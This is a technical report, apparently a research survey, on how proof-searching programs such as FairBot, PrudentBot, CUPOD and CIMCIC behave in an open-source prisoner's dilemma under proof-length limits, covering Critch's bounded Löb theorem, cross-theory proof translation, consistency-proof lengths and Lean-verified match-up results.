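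For the proof, choose a length g(k) that grows faster than lg k but slowly enough that f(k) outgrows E(g(k)). If f(k) = k and E is linear, the square root of k works. When k is 10¹², for example, lg k is about 40 and g(k) is a million. In the lines below, f and g stand for f(k) and g(k), e stands for E(g(k)), and s stands for a length of at most a constant multiple of lg k. Each line holds for all sufficiently large k:

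1. T ⊢ ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)) (parametric diagonal lemma)
2. T ⊢ □_s (ψ(k) → (□_g ψ(k) → p(k))) (fill in k in the proof of line 1)
3. T ⊢ □_g ψ(k) → □_e □_g ψ(k) (T can check a proof of length g)
4. T ⊢ □_g ψ(k) → □_f p(k) (lines 2 and 3, because s + g + e and a constant fit within f)
5. T ⊢ □_g ψ(k) → p(k) (line 4 and the hypothesis)
6. T ⊢ ψ(k) (lines 1 and 5)
7. T ⊢ □_g ψ(k) (fill in k in the proof of line 6, which takes less than g characters)
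8. T ⊢ p(k) (lines 5 and 7)

Apart from the lengths, this is the usual proof of Löb's theorem. The length requirements all hold once k exceeds the threshold k̂. Line 7 requires g to exceed the length needed to fill in k, which is a constant plus lg k. Line 4 requires f to exceed the length needed to check a proof of length g. Critch therefore requires f(k) to outgrow E applied to any constant multiple of lg k. If E is linear, f(k) must eventually exceed every constant multiple of lg k.

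The following example, derived here, shows that some such condition is necessary. Let p(k) be the false statement "k ≠ k", and let f(k) be half of lg k. A proof of p(k) must contain the digits of k, so it has more than f(k) characters. T proves this, and so proves that □_f p(k) is false. The hypothesis of the theorem therefore holds for every k, even though p(k) is never true. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* restates the condition to require only that f(k) exceed *some* positive multiple of lg k, which this example shows is too weak. The paper's results are unaffected, because they use f(k) = k or f(k) = k/2.

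T must also be able to *prove* that f grows fast enough, a condition that Critch's statement leaves implicit. Suppose f(k) is k if T has no proof of 0 = 1 of at most k characters, and 0 otherwise. If T is consistent, f(k) always equals k. But T proves that 0 = 1 has no proof of at most f(k) characters, because either there is no such proof up to k characters or the limit is 0. The hypothesis then holds with 0 = 1 as p, so without this condition the theorem would imply that T is inconsistent. (This example is also derived here.) Levine may have this condition in mind when asking for a proof of the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires. For simple limits such as f(k) = k, the growth is easy to prove once E has a known bound. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a polynomial bound of degree 16 for a concrete system, which is enough for the theorem with f(k) = k.

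### Two FairBots with the same limit

Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)". T proves from the source code that □_k p(k) → p(k) holds for all k. The theorem applies with f(k) = k, so T proves that FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy for all k above some threshold.

The programs must also be able to find a proof within their limit. The theorem gives one proof, of some fixed length N, that covers all k above the threshold. Filling in a particular k gives a proof of about 2N + lg k characters. Doubling k adds only one character, so the proof fits once k is large enough. Both programs then find it, cooperate and get 2 each.

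Two differently written FairBots with the same limit k also cooperate when k is large, by a slight variation of the argument, derived here. Let p(k) be the sentence that both cooperate, and take f(k) = k/2. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 characters. Each program needs a proof that the other cooperates, and deriving this from the proof of p(k) adds at most a constant multiple of lg k characters. The extra length didn't matter in the unbounded proof, and here it fits within the remaining k/2 characters when k is large. Both programs therefore find their proofs and cooperate. T proves this implication for all large k, so the theorem again gives a threshold above which both cooperate.

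### Different limits

Now let one program be FairBot(m) and the other FairBot(n). If m and n can be any two large numbers, cooperation can fail. Suppose m is a million and n is a number with ten million random digits. The source code of FairBot(n) contains these digits, and because they are random, there is no shorter way to write them. Any proof that FairBot(n) cooperates has to specify that program, so it has more than a million characters. FairBot(m) therefore finds no proof and defects, and FairBot(n) then defects too, despite its much larger limit. Raising m doesn't remove the problem, because we can always choose an n with more than m digits.

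Critch deals with this by letting a program search further when its opponent's code is longer. Let G be an increasing function, and let ℓ be the length of the opponent's source code. A program X(k) is *G-fair* if T proves, for every opponent and every k:

*If there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that the opponent cooperates with X(k), then X(k) cooperates with the opponent.*

A G-fair program reliably rewards cooperation that is easy enough to prove. A FairBot that searches up to k + G(ℓ) characters is G-fair. CooperateBot is G-fair for any G, because it always cooperates. PrudentBot is not G-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot even after proving that CooperateBot cooperates. G-fairness doesn't protect a program from exploitation. FairBot relies on the soundness of T for that protection.

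**Robust cooperation theorem.** Let f be an increasing function that satisfies the growth condition of the Parametric Bounded Löb theorem but grows more slowly than k, and let G(ℓ) be greater than 6f(2^ℓ). Then for any two G-fair programs X and Y there is a threshold r such that X(m) and Y(n) cooperate with each other whenever m and n both exceed r.

The proof handles all pairs of limits at once. Let p(k) be the sentence "for all m and n greater than k, X(m) and Y(n) cooperate with each other". Suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. To apply it to particular programs, we have to fill in two numbers. By the second row of the table above, filling in m gives a proof of 2f(k) + lg m + C characters, where C is a constant. Filling in n as well gives

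4f(k) + 2 lg m + lg n + 3C.

For Y(n) to find this proof, it must fit within n + G(ℓ), where ℓ is now the length of X(m). For large n, the limit n covers lg n + 3C. The code of X(m) contains m, so ℓ is greater than lg m, and the allowance G(ℓ) is greater than 6f(m). This covers 4f(k) + 2 lg m, because k is smaller than m and lg m is smaller than f(m). So Y(n) finds the proof and cooperates. The same calculation with the roles reversed shows that X(m) does too.

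This holds for all m and n greater than k, so p(k) is true. The argument can be formalized in T for every sufficiently large k, so T proves □_f p(k) → p(k), and the Parametric Bounded Löb theorem gives p(k) for all k above a threshold. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch 2019, *Journal of Symbolic Logic*) contains both results.

The program with the smaller limit doesn't have to retrace its opponent's search. Suppose m is a million, n is a billion, and both limits are above the threshold. FairBot(m) has to prove that FairBot(n)'s search succeeds, and for this it only needs to show that a suitable proof of at most a billion characters exists. The proof of p(k), with both numbers filled in, shows this in a few lines.

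The program with the larger limit cannot retrace the smaller search either. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are about 10^2,000,000 texts of up to a million characters, so a record of that search would be far too long to fit into a billion characters. Both programs depend on the same kind of short proof.

These numbers also show that checking texts in alphabetical order is hopeless in practice, whatever the limit. But neither of Critch's theorems depends on the search order. As *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* points out, if the right proof came first, both programs would finish in a fraction of a second. A commenter on *AI cooperation in practice* suggested that the programs could send each other their proofs, so that each only has to check one. The limit would then be the length of the longest proof a program will read.

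### How large does the allowance have to be?

The condition in the theorem can make the allowance quite large, although Critch describes it on the blog as a small term that adjusts for the size of the input. Suppose E is linear and f(k) = (lg k)². Then f(2^ℓ) = ℓ², so G(ℓ) must be greater than 6ℓ². Against an opponent with 1,000 characters of source code, the program needs an allowance of more than six million characters.

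The result also depends heavily on E. With the degree-16 bound of Duclaux and colleagues, f(k) would have to outgrow (lg k)¹⁶. The allowance for the same opponent would then be roughly 6 × 1,000¹⁶ = 6 × 10⁴⁸ characters.

Most of this allowance is unnecessary, by an argument derived here. Critch's calculation uses it to cover the term 4f(k), but each program's own limit can cover that term, because k is smaller than both m and n, and f grows more slowly than k. The allowance then only has to cover the characters needed to mention the opponent's limit. Under Critch's rules for counting proof length, that takes at most four times the number of digits in the limit, including the step from "both cooperate" to "the opponent cooperates". So G(ℓ) = 4ℓ would be enough, or 4,000 characters for an opponent of 1,000 characters. Critch's rules don't count the characters needed to check that m and n are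 greater than k. Including them would raise the figure, but the allowance would still not depend on f.

A much smaller allowance wouldn't work for every pair, because a program has to be able to write down its opponent. But this requirement only matters when the number of digits in one program's limit is about as large as the number of characters the other can search, which wouldn't happen with practical limits. FairBots with no allowance therefore cooperate as long as their limits aren't that far apart. The following version, also derived here, makes this precise.

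FairBot(m) and FairBot(n) cooperate without an allowance whenever m and n are both greater than some fixed threshold r and neither is greater than the tenth power of the other.

1. Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot(m) and FairBot(n) cooperate for all m and n greater than k such that m ≤ n¹⁰ and n ≤ m¹⁰". Suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most √k characters.
2. Filling in m and n gives a proof of at most 4√k characters plus some extra length. The extra length pays for writing the two numbers and checking that they meet the conditions. It grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits in m and n.
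3. Since m ≤ n¹⁰, m has at most about ten times as many digits as n. The extra length is therefore tiny compared with n when n is large. So is 4√k, because k is smaller than n. The proof fits within n characters, and by the same argument it fits within m characters.
4. Both programs find their proofs and cooperate, so p(k) is true. T can verify steps 1 to 3 for all large k, and the Parametric Bounded Löb theorem with f(k) = √k gives the result.

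The argument assumes that E grows no faster than some polynomial, as the bound of Duclaux and colleagues ensures for their system. Another fixed power could replace the tenth, though a larger one may raise the threshold. Limits of a million and a billion easily meet the condition, since a billion is a million to the power of 1.5. Two designers who choose ordinary round numbers therefore don't need to worry about the difference between them, provided both numbers are large enough.

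### When one limit is too small

A limit below the threshold can prevent cooperation, and the other designer can't compensate for it. If FairBot(m) can't find a proof that its opponent cooperates, it defects. The sentence "FairBot(m) cooperates" is then false, so a sound theory has no proof of it at any length. FairBot(n) therefore also defects, however large n is, and both players get 1.

Each designer therefore loses one point when a limit is too small. Neither is open to exploitation, because a FairBot over a sound theory can't be exploited, whatever its limit.

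Agents with proof-length limits below the threshold k̂ don't necessarily defect. Critch's argument works only above k̂, but a shorter proof that it doesn't cover might exist. Nobody has calculated k̂. The proof shows that it exists by comparing the growth rates of functions, and calculating its value would require the exact length of each step in a specific proof system.

Levine lists this as an open problem and notes that an explicit polynomial bound would show what proof-length limit is enough for cooperation, rather than only that some limit is. As a first step, Levine proposes programming a bounded proof search in a weak system, giving it two specific agents, and recording the smallest limit k at which they cooperate. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* calls more generally for a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths. One could then extend the Haskell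 program that computes the outcomes of unbounded matches so that it also reports the limit each program needs.

In the robust cooperation theorem, the threshold r also depends on both programs, X and Y. No single r works for every pair of G-fair programs, because a program can include a long computation that a proof must cover to establish how the program behaves. A designer who has tested a FairBot against its own copy therefore can't be certain that the limit is high enough for somebody else's version. The safest response is to set the limit far higher than seems necessary. Against FairBots, the only drawback of a higher limit is longer search time, and for a clearly written opponent the required proof should grow by only a few characters each time the limits double.

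Both of Critch's theorems assume a single theory T. The definition of G-fairness refers to proofs in T for both programs, and the calculation above assumes that a valid proof for one program is also valid for the other. Slepnev had remarked that Coop(N) also includes programs that use theories stronger than T, but did not calculate how this affects proof lengths. If one program accepts only PA proofs and the other only ZFC proofs, at least one of them needs a translated proof, which must also fit within that program's length limit.

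## What happens when both the theory and the length limit differ?

Suppose one designer submits a FairBot that searches PA proofs of up to a million characters, and another submits one that searches ZFC proofs of up to a billion. The shared-core theorem allows different theories but doesn't account for proof length, and Critch's theorems allow different limits only within a single theory. We can combine the two arguments if we also account for how much longer a proof in the core becomes when we turn it into one that each program accepts.

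### The shared-core argument with lengths

Let FairBot₁(m) search for proofs in T₁ with length limit m + G(ℓ), and let FairBot₂(n) search for proofs in T₂ with length limit n + G(ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. Let R be a shared core of T₁ and T₂. Suppose that any R proof of x characters can be translated into a proof of at most t(x) characters in each of T₁ and T₂, and that R can prove this. We call t the *translation bound*.

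No published theorem seems to cover this case. The following sketch was derived for this report, and it uses Critch's assumptions about proof lengths without checking that they hold for a particular R.

1. Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot₁(m) and FairBot₂(n) cooperate for all m and n greater than k". Suppose R proves p(k) in at most f(k) characters, where f grows fast enough for the Parametric Bounded Löb theorem.
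2. Filling in m and n gives an R proof that FairBot₂(n) cooperates. As in the case of a single theory, about 4ℓ characters go on mentioning the opponent's limit. Let a be the number of remaining characters, which is at most a constant multiple of f(m).
3. The translated proof in T₁ has at most t(a + 4ℓ) characters. Since a + 4ℓ is no greater than the larger of 2a and 8ℓ, this is at most t(2a) + t(8ℓ).
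4. FairBot₁ finds the translated proof if t(2a) ≤ m and t(8ℓ) ≤ G(ℓ). The same reasoning applies to FairBot₂, so both cooperate and p(k) is true.
5. R can verify steps 1 to 4 for all large k. The Parametric Bounded Löb theorem, applied to R, then gives p(k) for all k above some threshold.

In principle, the allowance can cover any increase in proof length from translation, because the designers can set G(ℓ) to t(8ℓ). For an opponent with 1,000 characters of code, the allowance is then 80,000 characters if t(x) = 10x, 64 million if t(x) = x², and a number with more than 2,400 digits if t(x) = 2ˣ.

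The program's own limit is more restrictive, since it has to cover t(2a). If t is a polynomial, we can ensure this by choosing f to be a small enough root of k (assuming, as before, that the proof expansion function E is at most polynomial). But a is larger than the number of binary digits in m, so if t(x) = 2ˣ, then t(2a) is more than m² and step 4 fails.

A designer could avoid this by writing the limit as t(m) instead of m. The code still contains only the digits of m, but the translation of any R proof of up to m characters fits within the limit. This works for any t that R can prove is defined for every number. It doesn't help in practice if t is exponential, because no computer could store the proofs.

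### How much does translation cost?

For the theories a designer is likely to choose, translation adds little to the length of a proof. If EA is the core and T₁ extends it in the same language, we only need to put fixed proofs of EA's axioms before the core proof, so t(x) is x plus a constant. For ZFC, we also have to replace each arithmetical symbol with its set-theoretic definition. If the proof system allows abbreviations, this should multiply the length by roughly a constant. Monroe (2026) uses the same device in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* to embed the weak theory S¹₂ in stronger ones with a polynomial increase in proof length.

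The two programs may also use different formats for proofs. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, notes that a proof in one standard calculus for first-order logic can be translated into another with only a polynomial increase in length. Designers who pick different standard calculi therefore stay within the range that the sketch allows.

Restrictions on how a proof may reuse its own results increase its length more. In most systems, a line can serve as a premise for any number of later lines. If a FairBot instead requires tree-like proofs, in which each line can serve as a premise only once, the proof has to derive a line again each time it needs it. Pudlák warns that this can increase the length exponentially, and the sketch doesn't work with exponential growth.

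The increase in proof length can be far greater for a FairBot that accepts only cut-free (lemma-free) proofs. Removing cuts can lengthen a proof by more than any *elementary* function, meaning any fixed stack of exponentials such as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of x. These are worst cases, and the proof that two FairBots need may have a cut-free version much shorter than that. But there is no general guarantee of this, and accepting only cut-free proofs has no obvious benefit for a FairBot.

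### Does a stronger theory find shorter proofs?

A stronger theory can prove more sentences, and it can also give much shorter proofs of some sentences that the weaker theory already proves. Gödel pointed out this *speed-up* in 1936, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved a general version in 1971. Let T be a theory that contains basic arithmetic, and let φ be a sentence that T doesn't prove. Then for every computable function h, some theorem of T has a proof of some length x in T+φ but no proof of h(x) or fewer characters in T.

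For any sentence s, T+φ proves "φ or s" in only slightly more characters than it takes to write "φ or s" down, because φ is an axiom. T proves "φ or s" exactly when T+¬φ proves s. If a computable h limited the lengths of the T proofs, we could decide whether T+¬φ proves s by searching all T proofs up to that length for one of "φ or s". But T+¬φ is a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, and no algorithm can decide what such a theory proves, so no such h exists.

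For FairBot, a computable increase in the length limit can still make up for a weaker theory, by an argument derived here. The argument relies on the fact that FairBot only looks for proofs of sentences of the form "X returns C". To find the limit a FairBot over PA needs to match a FairBot over ZFC with limit x, we list all ZFC proofs of up to x characters that end in a sentence of this form. If ZFC is sound, these sentences are true, so PA proves them as well, and we can search until we find a PA proof of each. The limit we need is the length of the longest of these PA proofs. It is computable, but it may be far too large to use.

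When two FairBots play each other, even this smaller speed-up makes almost no difference, because the proof they need already exists in the core as a fixed argument with two numbers filled in. Even if the FairBot over ZFC finds a proof much shorter than any PA proof of the same sentence, the FairBot over PA only has to confirm that proof, as in the unbounded game. According to Pudlák, S¹₂ can confirm a proof in any theory whose axioms a computer can recognize quickly, and the confirmation is only polynomially longer than the proof.

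Speed-up matters when the opponent's cooperation depends on a mathematical fact that is easy to prove in one theory and hard to prove in another. One example is a bounded version of WaitFairBot, derived here, which first checks all PA proofs of up to N characters and defects if any of them proves a contradiction. Otherwise it behaves like a bounded FairBot over PA. Proving that it cooperates requires proving that the first search finds no contradiction, which is PA's finitistic consistency statement for N.

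Let N be 10¹⁰⁰. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so a proof in PA+1 only has to substitute N, which takes a few hundred characters. A proof in PA needs at least N^ε characters, by Friedman's lower bound. For proof systems with a rule for naming an object that has been shown to exist, Pudlák reports a sharper bound of about N/(log N)², or roughly 10⁹⁵ characters, ignoring a constant factor. A FairBot over PA with a limit of a trillion therefore defects against this program, and both get 1. A FairBot over PA+1 with the same limit gets 2, provided the limits are above the threshold for Löbian cooperation.

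A FairBot over PA could not prove that the unbounded WaitFairBot cooperates, however long it searched. Against a bounded opponent, a high enough length limit can make up for a weaker theory, because PA can prove each finitistic consistency statement by checking a finite list of proofs, though the longer search takes more computation.

### Is there a bounded PrudentBot?

The unbounded PrudentBot uses one theory to prove that its opponent cooperates and a stronger one to prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, so it was unclear how to build a version that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* lists the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem.

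Duclaux and colleagues answer it by writing the program, PrudentBot(k), which looks for both proofs in the same theory and with the same length limit, k. It defects against CooperateBot, as it should, but they could not determine whether it cooperates with a copy of itself or with FairBot(k). In each case, both programs cooperate if the second proof fits within k characters and defect otherwise.

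The difficulty is that PrudentBot(k) has to prove that another search of length k fails. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that this can't always be done within k characters, even though a failed search is a finite fact. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, which is impossible in a sound theory. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. If a proof of at most k characters could always establish what a program does after a failed search of length k, there would be such a proof that AntiBot defects, and AntiBot's search would have found it.

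This doesn't settle the matter for PrudentBot, because AntiBot's search is unusual in being about itself. Proving that FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot requires showing that no proof of at most k characters concludes that DefectBot cooperates. Any contradiction would yield such a proof in a few extra steps. The check is therefore about as hard as proving the finitistic consistency statement for k.

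Pudlák proved that PA, ZF, and every finitely axiomatized *sequential* theory (one that can code finite sequences of its objects) have a proof of that statement whose length is at most polynomial in k. The usual way to prove a theory consistent is to show that its axioms are true, that its rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. A theory can't define truth for all its own sentences, but a proof of at most k characters contains only formulas of limited complexity, and the theory can define truth for those. Writing out this partial definition and proving that it works takes a number of characters polynomial in k.

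For finitely axiomatized sequential theories with the naming rule above, the upper bound is a constant multiple of k, while the lower bound is about k/(log k)². The proof that PrudentBot(k) needs could therefore be slightly too long or slightly too short. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles which, and by convention they report the outcomes assuming it is too long.

### Two ways to make the check succeed

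While this question remains open, a designer can use either of the following two versions of PrudentBot, both derived here. Each cooperates with its own copies and with FairBot(k) once k is large enough.

One version of PrudentBot uses a single theory T but two length limits. Let PrudentBot(k, K), with K > k, search for a proof of up to k characters that the opponent cooperates and a proof of up to K characters that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Suppose T is sound, sequential and finitely axiomatized, and contains S¹₂, as EA does.

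1. T proves in polynomially many characters that it has no contradiction of length k or slightly more. It follows that T has no proof of at most k characters that DefectBot cooperates.
2. So for some polynomial q, T proves in at most q(k) characters that PrudentBot(k, K) defects against DefectBot. If K is at least q(k), the check succeeds.
3. T can verify steps 1 and 2 for all k at once, because S¹₂ can verify Pudlák's construction, as stated in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020).
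4. Let p(k) be the sentence that both copies cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 characters, each copy can also prove that the other cooperates. By step 3 the checks succeed, so p(k) is true.
5. T proves step 4 for all large k, and the Parametric Bounded Löb theorem then gives p(k) above some threshold.

The other version uses PA to prove cooperation and PA+1 to do the check, like the unbounded PrudentBot, with a limit of k for both. PA+1 proves the finitistic consistency statement for k in about lg k characters plus a constant, so the check fits easily within the limit. Steps 4 and 5 work as before, with PA in place of T. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets there is no stronger system, only a larger budget. This is true in their framework, where all programs share one proof system, but a designer can choose a second one.

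The longer search is more sensitive to differences between designers. When PrudentBot(k₁, K₁) meets PrudentBot(k₂, K₂), the first program's check succeeds if K₁ is at least q(k₂), and the second program's check succeeds if K₂ is at least q(k₁). If both checks succeed, the programs cooperate, provided k₁ and k₂ are large and not too far apart. If K₁ is less than about k₂^ε, the first program's check fails and both programs defect. This resembles the rule for unbounded PrudentBots, with limits in place of levels.

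A high limit can therefore prevent cooperation, although it never did so between FairBots. Suppose a single-theory PrudentBot checks proofs of up to 10¹² characters and meets a FairBot with a limit of 10¹⁸. By the sharper lower bound, and again ignoring a constant factor, the check needs a proof of hundreds of trillions of characters. This exceeds PrudentBot's limit, so both programs defect. If PrudentBot instead checks in PA+1 and FairBot uses PA, PrudentBot needs only about 60 binary digits to write down FairBot's limit.

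### What if the opponent's theory is stronger than the check?

In the unbounded game, a PrudentBot that checks in PA+1 always rejects a FairBot over PA+1. With proof-length limits, it can accept one, because PA+1 proves its own finitistic consistency statements in polynomial length. In principle, it can even check a FairBot over ZFC, since ZFC has only finitely many proofs up to a given length and a proof in PA+1 can go through them all. But the length of that proof is exponential in the FairBot's limit.

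Pudlák conjectures that if T proves that S is consistent, then no polynomial in n bounds the length of the shortest S proofs that T has no contradiction of at most n characters. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains that, if this is true, any proof available to a sceptic who accepts only a weak system would rule out only contradictions in PA that are much shorter than the proof. A PrudentBot whose checking theory is too weak would be in the same position, and would need a checking limit far above its opponent's.

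The table shows what it costs to check a FairBot with limit n.

| Checking theory | FairBot's theory | Characters needed for the check |
|---|---|---|
| PA+1 | PA | About lg n, plus a constant |
| PA | PA | At least n^ε, at most a polynomial in n |
| PA | PA+¬Con(PA) | At least n^ε, at most a polynomial in n |
| PA | PA+1 | More than any polynomial in n, if Pudlák's conjecture is true |

The third row follows from a theorem by Monroe. If a theory has polynomial proofs of its own finitistic consistency, and S¹₂ proves that adding an axiom preserves consistency, then the theory also has polynomial proofs of the extended theory's finitistic consistency. As in the unbounded game, a false theory can be easier to check than a true one.

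Some true extensions can be checked with short proofs as well. Freund and Pakhomov showed this in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) for PA plus a weakened consistency statement that PA still can't prove. Pavel Hrubeš constructed other examples with a variant of Rosser's sentence. Nobody has found an exact criterion for which extensions can be checked this way. Monroe proposed one in the first version of the 2026 paper and later refuted it using Hrubeš's construction.

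Pudlák's conjecture was still open in 2026, and a proof would be a major result in complexity theory. In 1989, Jan Krajíček and Pudlák linked a weaker form of it to *propositional proof systems*, which are methods for proving formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", whose proofs a computer can check quickly. A system is *optimal* if no other system has proofs that are more than polynomially shorter. No optimal system exists exactly when, for every theory S, there is a consistent theory T that S can't check in polynomial length. If no optimal system exists, then NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP.

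Whether one checking theory could be good enough for PrudentBot against every opponent depends on whether an optimal proof system exists. If such a system P exists, then by Monroe's account of the 1989 construction, S¹₂ plus the axiom that P proves only valid formulas is such a theory. A PrudentBot that used it could check a bounded FairBot over any consistent theory with quickly recognizable axioms, with a proof-length limit polynomial in the FairBot's limit, although the polynomial would depend on the FairBot's theory. If no optimal system exists, a PrudentBot using any sound checking theory will fail to check some FairBots that use true theories, unless its limit grows faster than any polynomial in theirs. Monroe shows that the theories of these unchecked FairBots would include every theory that adds the exact value of a large enough Busy Beaver number (the longest that a halting program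 of a given size can run) to a weak base theory.

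## Which match-ups between bounded agents have been proved or machine-checked?

Most results about modal agents such as PrudentBot concern programs with unlimited search. According to a 2021 correction to the online record of the 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues, nobody had yet proved bounded analogues of its results. Barasz and colleagues had written that bounded variants of Löb's theorem were "well-known among logicians", so readers could build bounded versions of all the paper's agents, and all its theorems would hold with the right limits.

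Critch's Parametric Bounded Löb theorem settled how two bounded FairBots play. Agents that have to prove a search fails, such as PrudentBot, are harder to analyze, because the outcome depends on whether that proof fits within the length limit. Researchers have therefore had to work through the pairs individually.

### Match-ups that Löb's theorem settles

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* compares the bounded FairBot, DUPOC(k), with its mirror image, CUPOD(k) ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection"). CUPOD(k) defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Like DUPOC, it needs a large enough k. For example, CUPOD(10) finds no proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. If the proof system is sound, CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates.

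For large k, CUPOD defects against its own copy, even though it seems more generous than DUPOC. This is the bounded version of the mirror-image result derived at the start of this report, and it follows from the Parametric Bounded Löb theorem in the same way as cooperation between two copies of DUPOC(k). In the paper's survey of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95% predicted that two copies of DUPOC would defect.

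"Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs" also applies this to human institutions. An institution that cooperates only because it doesn't understand its counterpart may defect once the two become transparent to each other. The paper suggests that institutions about to become transparent should first move from CUPOD-like to DUPOC-like policies.

Another program, CIMCIC(k) ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation"), cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". It is unexploitable if the proof system is sound, because whenever it cooperates, the statement it proved is true and so the opponent cooperates too.

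Two CIMCICs cooperate for all large k, even though each might seem stuck waiting for the other to commit. If there is a proof of at most k/2 characters that both cooperate, a few more lines turn it into a proof of each program's conditional, so both do cooperate. For large k, the Parametric Bounded Löb theorem then removes the assumption that such a proof exists. The same argument works for CIMCIC(k) against DUPOC(k).

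These results assume equal limits, but CIMCIC also works with unequal ones, by an argument derived in this report. Adding one line to any proof that the opponent cooperates gives a proof of CIMCIC's conditional. A CIMCIC with a slightly larger search limit is therefore G-fair, so Critch's robust cooperation theorem applies to it. The same step extends the shared-core theorem to unbounded CIMCICs that use different theories.

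### Programs that cooperate with some probability

Randomized programs can also achieve Löbian cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* describes a probabilistic DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. If not, it defects. When the proof-length limit k is large and q is at least 0.5, the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2q − 1.

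To prove this, let p(k) be the sentence "the program cooperates with its copy with probability at least q". A proof of p(k) within the limit makes p(k) true, so the Parametric Bounded Löb theorem applies. Each copy then defects with probability 1 − q, so at least one defects with probability at most 2(1 − q), and both cooperate with probability at least 1 − 2(1 − q). If the copies' random choices are independent, both cooperate with probability q². For q = 0.9, the probability that both cooperate is at least 0.8 in general and exactly 0.81 if the choices are independent.

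With the payoffs used here, each copy averages 1 + q points, whether or not their choices are independent. The program can now be exploited in a single match, since it may cooperate when its opponent happens to defect.

The probability q is also a new setting that designers can disagree on. Suppose one designer chooses 0.9 and the other 0.95. The 0.95 program needs a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least 0.95, but the opponent never cooperates with probability above 0.9. A sound theory has no such proof, so the 0.95 program always defects, and then so does the other. A small difference in q lowers both players' payoffs by almost a full point.

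Designers can avoid this by separating the probability a program demands from the probability it offers. If each program's offer is at least as high as the other's demand, the Löbian argument works for large limits. If either offer is too low, both programs defect. A program that demands 0.9 and offers 0.99 therefore leaves some room for disagreement. (The averages, the mismatch and this remedy are derived here.)

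### What have the Lean formalizations checked?

These proofs are easy to get wrong by hand, and two projects in 2026 used the proof checker Lean to verify them. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* gives hand-written proofs of how nine programs play against one another and against copies of themselves, which makes 45 pairings. The project also built an automated pipeline that takes a strategy described in ordinary language and produces Lean-verified theorems about its outcomes. The pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 theorems on its own, and the hand-written proofs already settle the other five.

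Duclaux and colleagues decide 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months, while the authors designed the definitions and theorem statements. Lean checks every step, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proofs. A reader who trusts Lean and the logic library it builds on needs to check only ten definitions to know what the theorems are about.

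Duclaux and colleagues prove the bounded Löb theorem in their formalization instead of assuming it. Critch derived the theorem from a list of assumptions about how efficient the proof system is, whereas their formalization uses one specific system, based on PA, and proves the properties the theorem needs. This system writes numbers in binary and has no abbreviations. The hardest part was proving the polynomial bound on proof expansion mentioned earlier, which took about 96,000 lines.

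Results that rely only on soundness hold for every limit k. For example, DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot however small k is, because it can't prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. Results that depend on the agent finding a proof, such as DUPOC's cooperation with a copy of itself, hold only for large k.

Every match in the formalization uses the same proof system and proof-length limit k for both programs, so the machine-checked results don't directly cover programs with different proof systems or limits.

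### What happens when FairBot meets its mirror image?

The 2022 paper conjectured that DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k) while CUPOD(k) cooperates. This would follow if the two programs had to make opposite moves, because DUPOC(k) is unexploitable and so can't cooperate while CUPOD(k) defects. But the programs being mirror images doesn't guarantee opposite moves because, as the paper points out, swapping C and D in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. If a system codes C as 0 and D as 1, for instance, a proof about cooperation might be shorter than the matching proof about defection.

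Duclaux and colleagues solve this with a proof system that treats the two moves alike. It adds two symbols to PA, one for each move, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. DUPOC(k) looks for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates with it. Swapping the moves turns this sentence into "DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k)", which is what CUPOD(k) tries to prove.
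3. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DUPOC(k) would cooperate and CUPOD(k) would defect, which is impossible because DUPOC(k) is unexploitable.
5. Both searches therefore fail. DUPOC(k) defects and gets 3, while CUPOD(k) cooperates and gets 0.

For step 2, the sentences must also use program names that respect the swap of the two move symbols. An ordinary code number would stay the same under the swap, so each program's name is built from those two symbols.

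This settles the conjecture for every k, but only for this proof system and equal proof-length limits. The outcome can change when the programs differ. This report derives the following results for the unbounded versions.

| FairBot's theory | CUPOD's theory | FairBot | CUPOD | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | PA | Defects | Cooperates | 3 and 0 |
| PA+1 | PA | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 and 2 |
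| PA | PA+1 | Defects | Defects | 1 and 1 |

FairBot has to prove that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD has to prove that FairBot defects. In both cases, this means proving that the other program's proof search fails. If a search in a theory fails, that theory is consistent, so each program's proof would also show that the other's theory is consistent.

If both use PA, Gödel's theorem rules out both proofs. FairBot therefore defects and CUPOD cooperates.

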